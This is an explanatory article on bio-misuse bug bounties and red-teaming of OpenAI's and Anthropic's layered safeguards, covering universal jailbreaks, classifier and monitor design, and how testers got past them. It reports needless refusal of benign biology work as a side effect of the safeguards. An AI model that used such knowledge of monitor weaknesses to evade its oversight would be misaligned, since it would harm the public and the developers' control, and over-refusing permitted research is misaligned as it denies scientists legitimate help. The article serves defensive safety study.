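# OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty

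## Biological misuse, layered safeguards and universal jailbreaks

In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first vetted outside researcher who could defeat the biological safeguards on its new model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required the winner to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions without setting off the automated checks around it. On July 9 OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private program and doubled the prize to $50,000. After July 27, GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 in the program.

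A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its developer's rules forbid. The prize was for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden requests. A researcher who got GPT-5.5 to give only one forbidden answer could receive at most a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI focused on universal jailbreaks because of what it thinks a would-be attacker lacks and how it has arranged its defenses.

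### What a model might supply to a novice

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned that the abilities that make a model useful to biologists, such as guiding laboratory experiments, could also help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats. Such people still need a laboratory and materials, which OpenAI considers a real but not absolute barrier. They also need practical knowledge of how to carry out a procedure, tell why it failed, and decide what to change on the next attempt. Scientists mostly learn this from one another in the laboratory, and much of it is never published. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment might give a novice the help that an experienced colleague would otherwise provide. OpenAI therefore withholds detailed step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting from the general public in sensitive areas of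 biology, and offers high-level explanation instead.

OpenAI is more concerned about models helping people reproduce known biological threats than invent new ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company worried mainly about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with." Helping non-experts do this is called novice uplift.

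How much uplift a model gives is hard to measure because nobody can run the dangerous experiment. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a harmless one with OpenAI. Nonexperts in a real biological laboratory followed AI guidance to learn how to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin, and the scientists reported that AI can raise novices' skills in complex experiments, whether for good or harmful purposes. The conclusions of a July 2025 review were more guarded. OpenAI had asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that lacked the usual refusals. The tool browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The experts thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgment. They thought less experienced users would still need hands-on skill,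 and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months, but they worried most about a resourceful novice who persists.

### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI addresses these worries with release rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds for biology and chemistry.

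A model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The help must go beyond what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a fact anyone could already look up does not count. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

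A model reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts in its most serious class. It also reaches that level if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

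ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, was the first product that OpenAI classed as High for biological risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. The classification was a precaution. In the agent's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any one of them looking decisive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised this choice in NTI's *Risky Business* as a practice for other developers to follow. OpenAI made the same choice for GPT-5 in August 2025, again without definitive evidence. A High label therefore indicates which safeguards OpenAI has switched on,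 but does not by itself prove that the model can do what the threshold describes.

### One forbidden request, layer by layer

OpenAI first used the safeguards that come with the label in ChatGPT agent and carried them over to GPT-5 almost unchanged. It calls the full set a safeguard stack. Suppose a member of the public asks GPT-5 why an experiment with a dangerous virus keeps failing.

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI divides biological content into three grades. Weaponization is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology is help that would meaningfully advance someone's work on a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use biology is general explanation that would not equip anyone to run an experiment. The virus question falls in the middle grade, where the safeguards hinder honest scientists most because a vaccine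 researcher and an attacker could ask the same question.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. To test this training on its own, OpenAI used difficult prompts from experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. The main GPT-5 reasoning model responded acceptably to 92.1 percent of them, compared with 82.9 percent for the older model o3. The other layers are meant to stop the remaining 8 percent or so from causing harm. Refusal training also makes models turn away harmless questions, at rates that have varied widely between models. According to figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking needlessly refused about 30 percent of a set of benign biology prompts, and the largest GPT-5.6 model refused about 1 percent.

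If the model does start to help, the next safeguard is moderation, a set of automated checks outside the model. A small, fast topical classifier sorts the conversation as biology or not biology, without assessing whether it is dangerous. OpenAI tuned it to miss as few biology conversations as possible. In tests it caught 96 percent of them, and about a quarter of what it flagged was not biology. These false alarms affect users little, because a flag only sends the conversation on for closer inspection.

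The closer inspection falls to a slower reasoning model, which OpenAI now calls a safety reasoner. This second model compares the exchange with the written policy, works out which grade of content it belongs to, and can block the answer before the user sees it. On a deliberately hard test set, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, it caught 83.8 percent of the forbidden content. Some 35 percent of what it flagged on that set was permissible. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline cases, so neither number describes a normal day, but OpenAI accepts that the system will sometimes block safe uses and says it chose that trade deliberately. The biologist with a legitimate virus question pays for it. (GPT-5.6 has an additional check that reads the model's internal activity.)

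Multiplying these figures together gives too optimistic an estimate of how many hard prompts get through every layer. If 8 percent get past the model's training, and the classifier and the reasoner together miss about 20 percent of what reaches them, the result is around 1.5 percent. But the rates come from different test sets, and multiplying them assumes that the layers fail independently, whereas an attacker looks for an input that makes them fail together. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two would be less likely to share a weakness.

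In addition to real-time checks, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers, including biological threat experts, to find accounts that repeatedly attempt misuse. It can ban those users or, in extreme cases, report them to the police. Before launching ChatGPT agent, the company tested this process on two days of traffic from its own testers. Every tester active on those days was queued for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts.

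Account enforcement can catch an attacker who has beaten the other layers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models and their safeguards, built a jailbreak that evaded every layer of protection on GPT-5. OpenAI replied that it was patching the vulnerability, and that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have raised numerous flags and been banned. That is a fair point about a clumsy attacker with one account, but it is weaker against someone who spreads the work over several. OpenAI has measures against repeat offenders but gives no success rate for them. Bans can also hit the wrong person, and OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain."

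The last part of the stack is an exemption for vetted organizations. Under a scheme now called Trusted Access for Biology Research, OpenAI gives their staff detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks weaponization. This removes most of the drawbacks described above for a virologist at an approved institute. But approval requires an application, institutional verification and a review of the intended use, and because the scheme admits only organizations, a biologist who works outside one can use only the public version. OpenAI also acknowledges that the scheme's safety now depends partly on the participants' security.

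### Why a reusable prompt worries developers more

OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on many different prohibited requests without the attacker having to redesign it for each one. The company has made preventing these jailbreaks the core of its biological safeguards, and says it is less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer.

This ranking follows from OpenAI's threat model, its account of who might attack and how. With outside experts, OpenAI mapped the stages by which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. It marked as critical the steps that an attacker cannot skip, that several kinds of attacker would share, and where AI help would matter most. Judging by this map, an attacker would have to keep returning to the model over weeks or months. One leaked answer covers only one step, and may not be enough even for that, because the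 attacker will have follow-up questions when the step goes wrong. OpenAI hypothesizes that a person who needs repeated, tailored help will run into refusals and bans often enough to be slowed down badly or to give up.

A universal jailbreak helps an attacker most when a project needs many answers, as rough arithmetic shows. OpenAI hired 19 testers with biology doctorates to attack GPT-5 through its API, and they produced 46 reports of possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours, or roughly 8 hours per report. Only three reports contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons development, and by its account the safety reasoner would have blocked those three. At 8 hours per question, an attacker who needed answers to fifty forbidden questions would spend about 400 hours on jailbreaks alone. If every attempt also carried a 5 percent chance of a ban (an invented figure),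 the chance of getting through all fifty on one account would be 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. A universal jailbreak that moderation does not detect removes both the repeated work and the risk of a ban. The attacker finds it once and can then ask further questions, including troubleshooting questions that nobody could have planned for.

The argument is persuasive for novices but less so for others. OpenAI's threat model also includes a second pathway, in which the model helps an expert create, modify and deploy a known threat. An expert stuck on one problem may need only one good answer, which friction spread over fifty questions does not prevent. The friction argument also barely addresses a patient user who asks only permissible questions and assembles the answers. OpenAI rates this danger as low, based on an experiment with ChatGPT agent. People with scientific training outside biology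 took two one-hour written quizzes about creating known biological agents, one with ordinary web search and one with the agent. Average scores with and without the agent were 50.5 and 44.7 percent on one topic, and 36.9 and 37.8 percent on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, but the study could have missed a modest one. A one-hour quiz is also a poor test of what someone could do with the weeks of persistence that the threat model describes.

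### How far the bug bounty analogy goes

The contest is modeled on the software industry's bug bounties, in which a company lists the products that outsiders may attack and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. A researcher who finds such a flaw reports it privately, with enough detail for the company's engineers to reproduce it. The engineers confirm the flaw and judge how serious it is, and the company pays the researcher and releases a fix. The company has many skilled people testing its products and pays only for results, and the researchers have permission to do work that might otherwise get them sued or prosecuted.

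Much of this carries over to biological jailbreaks. A team at OpenAI checks whether a reported jailbreak is reproducible, confirms that the automated systems missed it, patches those systems, and considers whether the model needs retraining. Unlike many software makers, OpenAI runs its models on its own servers, so a fix reaches every user at once.

A jailbreak is harder to fix than a typical software flaw, which is in a particular piece of code, such as a missing check, and is gone once a programmer corrects it. Jailbreaks exploit behavior that a model learned in training, and the space of possible inputs is too large to search, so a filter that blocks one phrasing may miss a similar one. Making the filter strict enough to catch similar phrasings also blocks more legitimate biology requests, a side effect that software patches seldom have. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks are likely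 to exist for any model, and that it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

The work with UK AISI supports this. OpenAI says the institute's staff tested a prototype of the biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened it, and the staff then tested it again. The testers had access that ordinary attackers lack, including the text of the safety policy and the reasoning of the models that enforce it. Over four rounds before the launch of ChatGPT agent, they found seven universal attacks, all of which OpenAI patched. GPT-5 came out the next month with the same monitoring models, and the institute still found the jailbreak that defeated every layer. The patches are useful because each one removes an attack that somebody could have used, but these results mean that a bounty on a model has no natural end.

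OpenAI's stated purpose for the 2026 contest fits that more modest reading. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that it wanted to find out whether a reproducible universal jailbreak could override the model's biological guardrails after release, so it could learn from any such attack and respond quickly.

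## 2024 to 2025: Anthropic pays outsiders to test its safeguards

On August 8, 2024, twenty months before the GPT-5.5 contest, Claude's developer, Anthropic, announced rewards of up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks. The rewards covered high-risk fields, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* defined a universal jailbreak as one that could get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Participants would test a safeguard system that Anthropic had not yet released. The program was invitation-only and ran through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms. Experienced security researchers and people with a record of finding jailbreaks could apply until August 16.

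Anthropic already had an invitation-only program that paid for safety problems found in its released models. Its new program focused on universal jailbreaks and gave participants early access to unreleased safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) overstated the novelty a little when it reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs.

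### How the classifiers work

The invited researchers attacked a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic built them. Researchers first write a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the filters should allow and block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). A model without refusal training then writes many questions and answers, both allowed and forbidden. Other software translates and rewords this material and rewrites some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers train the filters on the result, and add harmless questions so that the filters do not learn to block everything. To cover a new threat, they can change the rules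 and repeat the process.

The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Because one high estimate is enough to end an answer, training gradually shifts from scoring the estimate at each token separately, p_t, to scoring the highest estimate so far, max(p_1, …, p_t).

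### The invited bounty

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their available time, experience and ethical judgment. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times. They included academics, professional testers and newcomers. Over two months they tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the prototype, to answer ten CBRN questions whose wording revealed no hazardous information. Anthropic told them how the system was built.

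Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and participants' reports that all this took 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually quotes the cautious end of that range, "over 3,000 hours."

The researchers put each question to a model without safeguards and turned its answers into a marking scheme, which a language model used to mark the participants' answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half of what the unguarded model scored on average. The top reward of $15,000 was for a single jailbreak that passed on all ten questions, and smaller payments rose with the number of questions answered. For most of the program, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

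Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Participants submitted 113 reports, nine of which got passing answers to more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report got passing answers to more than five, and the best participant reached six across all of their reports combined. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about hours worked.

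One report that first appeared to be a complete success depended on a deployment error, which let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues do not count this against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker would still have received the information. The researchers recommend testing the deployment as well as the classifiers.

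Only four reports got the model to answer the hardest question, while more than 30 did so for the easiest, so the same participants could have done much better or worse with a different ten questions. Many of the best-scoring reports also exploited weaknesses in the grader more than in the filters, and the grader had trouble telling harmless background knowledge from usable instructions. On the other hand, participants were paid once their answers had half the detail of the unguarded model's, so they had little reason to push further.

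Sharma and colleagues use the best participant's six out of ten to illustrate why partial success may not be enough for an attacker. If a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and the spread between the questions suggests that they are not.

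The researchers also reran a sample of the participants' prompts to see which part of the system was blocking them. Against a model with no safety training, 16 percent of the prompts succeeded. The rate was probably this low because participants had altered the questions to try to get past the filters. Ordinary refusal training lowered it only to 14 percent. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 percent.

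The prototype was robust, but it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public product. Anthropic then built a more tolerant version that blocked only chemical-weapons content. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and it required 23.7 percent more computation. When the researchers applied the same method to the full CBRN rules, refusals on Claude.ai came to about 1.74 percent. No bounty participant had attacked the chemical-weapons version. The evidence for its robustness came from automated tests, in which it cut the success rate of some 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86 to 4.4 percent.

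### The public demonstration

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safeguards online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a user complaining about "having the community do your work for you with no reward." On February 5, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to pass them with a universal jailbreak.

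Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number of participants passed the first level, so the count may leave out people who gave up before that. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of the four was a team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, whose jailbreak Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic called another participant's jailbreak borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes for some of the questions. The other two participants also got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000, more than it had promised.

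The demonstration produced a universal jailbreak when the invited bounty had not, and a likely reason is that its filter was less strict. Greater effort does not explain the difference, since the estimated hours were lower for the demonstration. Anthropic does not say outright which version of the filter it put online, but it presented the demonstration as a test before deployment, and the chemical-weapons questions match the more tolerant version. A filter that lets far more harmless conversations through is also easier for an attacker to get past. The task was also narrower, because a jailbreak had to work on eight questions in one field instead of ten across CBRN.

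Participants in the demonstration also got faster feedback. An automated grader marked their answers as they worked, whereas most of the invited researchers had one retry. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader and could test an answer only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and updated them. Anthropic changed so many things between the two tests that it is impossible to tell from the results how much each change mattered.

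### From the May 2025 bounty to the newer classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) asked for universal jailbreaks against an unreleased update to the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company was preparing for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter protections that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires for more dangerous models. OpenAI's framework similarly requires stricter protections for models rated High. The program closed on May 18. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a new program on Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on public sites. It did not say how many people took part in the May program or what they found.

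Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published some results in January 2026 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which compares four generations of the safeguards. They do not name the programs behind their figures, but the first system guarded the same model as the May bounty. Each test used eight CBRN questions and the half-detail standard. In the table, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on more than five questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it passed on all eight.

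| Safeguard system | Model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Internal probe, then a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

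The second system evaluates an answer together with the question that prompted it. This cut the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities by more than half but made the safeguards 50 percent more expensive to run. The third saves money by having a small classifier screen all traffic and pass about a tenth of it to a larger one. Unlike OpenAI's topical classifier, the small one checks for signs of a jailbreak.

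The fourth system first checks traffic with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1 percent to computation and refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries in a month of traffic. Anthropic describes that as an 87 percent drop from the original system, based on the 0.38 percent figure from 2025. The first system in the table refused 0.073 percent of traffic, and the second and third refused less than the fourth.

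Expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system that the bounty had missed. Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. Participants found none for the fourth system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but it received the fewest queries, 198,000. At the first system's rate of universal jailbreaks per query, that many queries would have produced about one, and the chance of seeing none would have been roughly one in three. This estimate treats the queries as independent tries, which they were not. Anthropic had also made the later contests more attractive by raising the top reward to $35,000, shifting money toward the most universal attacks and giving participants sample questions with their marking schemes. It replaced four of the eight questions too, so comparisons between the table's rows are rough.

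A jailbreak can also make a model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other. An attacker would therefore often get worse advice than the model could normally give. The researchers worry that the difference between the two suggests someone could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

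Anthropic disclosed less about these later contests than about the first two. It reported the number of participants, hours spent, outcomes and money paid for the invited bounty and the demonstration. For the four newer systems, it reported the number of queries, the outcomes, how long successful attacks took and the range of top rewards, but not the number of participants or the total paid. Its summary for general readers mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers, while the paper reports four against the first system in the table alone.

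### Fable 5 and a common scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic ran another external bounty before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. SecurityWeek reported that the bounty lasted more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists an external bug bounty among its tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so the result is probably weak evidence about its biology safeguards. At launch, Anthropic redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model.

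Disputes about what counts as a serious jailbreak began within days. Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the bypass was narrow and that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. In a separate case, a researcher published supposedly jailbroken answers. Anthropic replied that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information, Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported.

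Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now working with Anthropic on a common way to rate such findings. A draft that Anthropic published in July 2026 grades cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The second factor, universality, was the main test in the earlier bounties. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also announced a new HackerOne program for jailbreaks of the model, limited to cybersecurity.

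In August Anthropic loosened the biology filter. Its announcement, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), reported that a rewritten constitution had cut the number of biology conversations diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions, but the announcement doesn't mention a bounty on the classifier.

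## July to September 2025: OpenAI's first two bio bounties

OpenAI opened its first biological bounty on July 17, 2025, the day it released ChatGPT agent and about five months after Anthropic's public demonstration. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in computer security, chemical and biological risk, or AI red-teaming (authorized attempts to make a system fail so that its developer can fix it). Entrants had to find one prompt that would get the agent to answer all ten questions in an unpublished biosafety challenge. The prompt had to work from a clean chat, one with no earlier messages, so a jailbreak that needed a long exchange to prepare the model would not count.

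The first person to do this would receive $25,000. OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts, and said it might pay smaller sums for partial success. The $10,000 prize was for a less dangerous failure, because the team might have to find a new prompt for an eleventh question.

OpenAI invited some biological red-teamers it already trusted and took applications from others. Applicants submitted their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. They needed an existing ChatGPT account and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. Applications closed on July 29, the day testing began.

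The second contest covered GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on August 7. Its application portal, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), opened on August 25, and OpenAI announced the contest publicly on September 5. Applications closed at the end of September 15 and testing began the next day. The prizes, the number of questions, the vetting and the NDA were the same as in July.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that the winning prompt had to get its ten answers "without prompting moderation". Under the July wording, an entrant could arguably have won with answers that the automated checks flagged but that still reached the screen. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that this might happen because forbidden information could appear briefly in the agent's visible working even when the checks blocked its final answer. OpenAI thought such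 fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. The new condition brought the contest closer to the company's account of a real attack, in which repeated flags lead to a ban. OpenAI did not explain the change, which may only have spelled out what the judges already required.

### The bounties in OpenAI's case for release

OpenAI relied on the bounty program when it argued that both products were safe enough to release. In the agent's system card and in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it accepted that someone might discover a universal jailbreak after launch. It judged the risk acceptable because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people who sought dangerous material might be banned, and it expected the bounty and its repair team to deal with any jailbreak that became public. Besides receiving bounty reports, the repair team watched social media and other outside sites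 and looked for jailbreaks in ordinary users' biological queries.

The timing weakens the bounty's role in that argument. ChatGPT agent had been on sale for 12 days before the first entrants could start testing it, and GPT-5 had been available for 40 days. When OpenAI cited its bounty in the GPT-5 system card, it had announced only one contest, which was limited to ChatGPT agent. That contest could still have revealed flaws that affected GPT-5, because the two products used the same monitoring models, but it was much less likely to reveal a weakness in the refusals OpenAI had trained into GPT-5.

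### No published result

OpenAI has not published an outcome for either contest, including any winner, partial award or fix credited to an entrant. The announcements and the application portal give only the terms. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for other kinds of safety flaw and mentioned the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 contests as examples of its private campaigns, but did not give their results. When OpenAI described its biological safeguard testing for GPT-5.5 that April, it cited no result from either contest. The July 2026 page announcing its standing program does not mention them. Web and news searches in December 2026 also found no winner, award or credited fix.

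It is therefore unknown whether anyone cleared the ten questions or how many people tried. OpenAI gave no closing date for testing in either contest, so there was no obvious date to expect results. The NDA would also have prevented a successful entrant from describing the jailbreak. Anthropic had disclosed far more about its first two contests.

### UK AISI's testing from the inside

Much more is known about the government testing from the same summer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a collaboration, begun in May, in which UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The early rounds used an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards because ChatGPT agent was not yet finished.

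Besides the safety policy and the monitors' reasoning, OpenAI gave the institute's testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards and versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. On request, it switched off individual protections, including the account-ban system, so the testers could study one part of the stack at a time and keep going after being caught. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on the testers' findings.

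The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described problems that refusal training could not have solved, such as product configuration faults that let forbidden material pass in or out undetected by the moderation system. OpenAI fixed those faults through engineering changes, corrected its policy enforcement in other cases, and retrained weak classifiers. The institute had also found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, both by hand and with automated tools, and OpenAI kept these as a test set for later versions.

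According to OpenAI, the institute considered the full moderation system substantially stronger by the end of this period. Finding a universal attack that evaded all of it now took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes, as it did about the GPT-5 jailbreak, that it would probably have banned a real attacker. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but does not assess how strong the safeguards had become.

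The testers actually set off the flags, but the ban is only a prediction because OpenAI had turned bans off. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, an outside critique written after the agent's launch, doubted that bans would stop users with several accounts. It also pointed out that once OpenAI had fixed the flaws that red-teamers found, nobody could say how hard the next one would be to find. The institute's later view partly answers this, but it refers to "sophisticated techniques" without measuring the difficulty. The hours spent on the last successful attack, compared with the first, would have been more useful.

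### What testers with less access found

Besides the institute's work, OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards, close to the 4,720 hours that Anthropic's researchers estimated for their invited bounty. OpenAI did not break down the total in its announcement. The GPT-5 system card gives hours for only one of OpenAI's own biological red-teaming campaigns, roughly 380 hours of attacks through the API, so most of the 5,000 hours probably went into work that OpenAI has not itemized.

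The system cards do give results for several groups whose position was closer to that of a bounty entrant:

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 red-teamers with biosafety-relevant doctorates | ChatGPT agent, through a pre-release web page | 179 submissions | 16 above OpenAI's internal risk threshold |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | Three partial bypasses |
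| FAR.AI | GPT-5, through the API | 80 hours | Several partial bypasses and one possible full bypass with much worse answers |
| Participants on Gray Swan's platform | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports |

The testing by the 16 doctorate holders was probably the most similar to the contest, though all of them had tested OpenAI's biological safeguards before. They used the agent much as a customer would and tried to get the highest score they could on a rubric based on OpenAI's threat model. OpenAI says it either patched each of the 16 high-scoring submissions or decided on review that the content was permissible. It does not say how many were in each group, so the number of real failures could be from 0 to 16.

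FAR.AI, a research organization that tests AI safeguards, judged ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably. It also warned that the agent's defenses relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, which could make that monitoring a single point of failure. It found no attack on GPT-5 that got past every layer of defense and still produced good answers. Its one general-purpose technique got past some layers, but OpenAI says using it in practice would have triggered enforcement.

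The security company Gray Swan runs a platform where many people compete to break models. Its participants attacked GPT-5 on ten marking schemes for biological weapons questions, and just under 1 percent of their attempts became high-quality reports. OpenAI sorted the 277 reports into six groups and examined ten from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of those 60, and OpenAI attributed the other two to errors in the marking. This is encouraging, but finding no confirmed breach in a sample of 60 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent, or about 14 of the 277. That estimate also assumes the sample was random, which is only approximately true.

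### Inside access and ordinary access

The institute found universal attacks that got past the safeguards, while the outside groups in the table mostly found partial ones. Skill may explain some of the difference, and the testers also attacked different versions. But access matters a great deal when a system has several layers, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose that one attempt in 100 gets past the model's refusals and, independently, one in 100 gets past the monitor. A tester who can see only whether a full answer arrives will need about 10,000 attempts, on average, to get past both at once. A tester who can switch off either layer needs about 100 attempts against each, or 200 in total. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that testers try prompts at random, which competent ones don't, and that the two solutions still work when combined, which they may not. Still,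 it shows why attacking each layer separately helps a tester so much.

An outsider can recover some of this advantage. If the product shows whether the model refused or the monitor blocked the answer, the outsider can get past the refusals first and then work on the monitor. In the example, the monitor would catch about a hundred attempts in that second stage, all recorded against an account. People on Gray Swan's platform hit a block every four messages on average, so flags would build up quickly. OpenAI did not say in its published terms whether it suspended bans for bounty entrants. If bans still applied, an entrant could have lost the account needed to finish the contest.

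Seeing the monitor's reasoning also let the institute's testers learn why an answer was blocked and tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, while an ordinary user learns only that it was blocked. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports a similar experience. Anthropic gave government testers live classifier scores and access to models with different levels of protection, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defenses. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak they found, because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place.

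Anthropic recommends using both bounties and specialist teams. In its experience, bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialist teams find subtle flaws that take deep technical knowledge to spot. Its own contests support this. Experts found universal jailbreaks that a bounty had missed, but participants in the public demonstration also found one without inside access.

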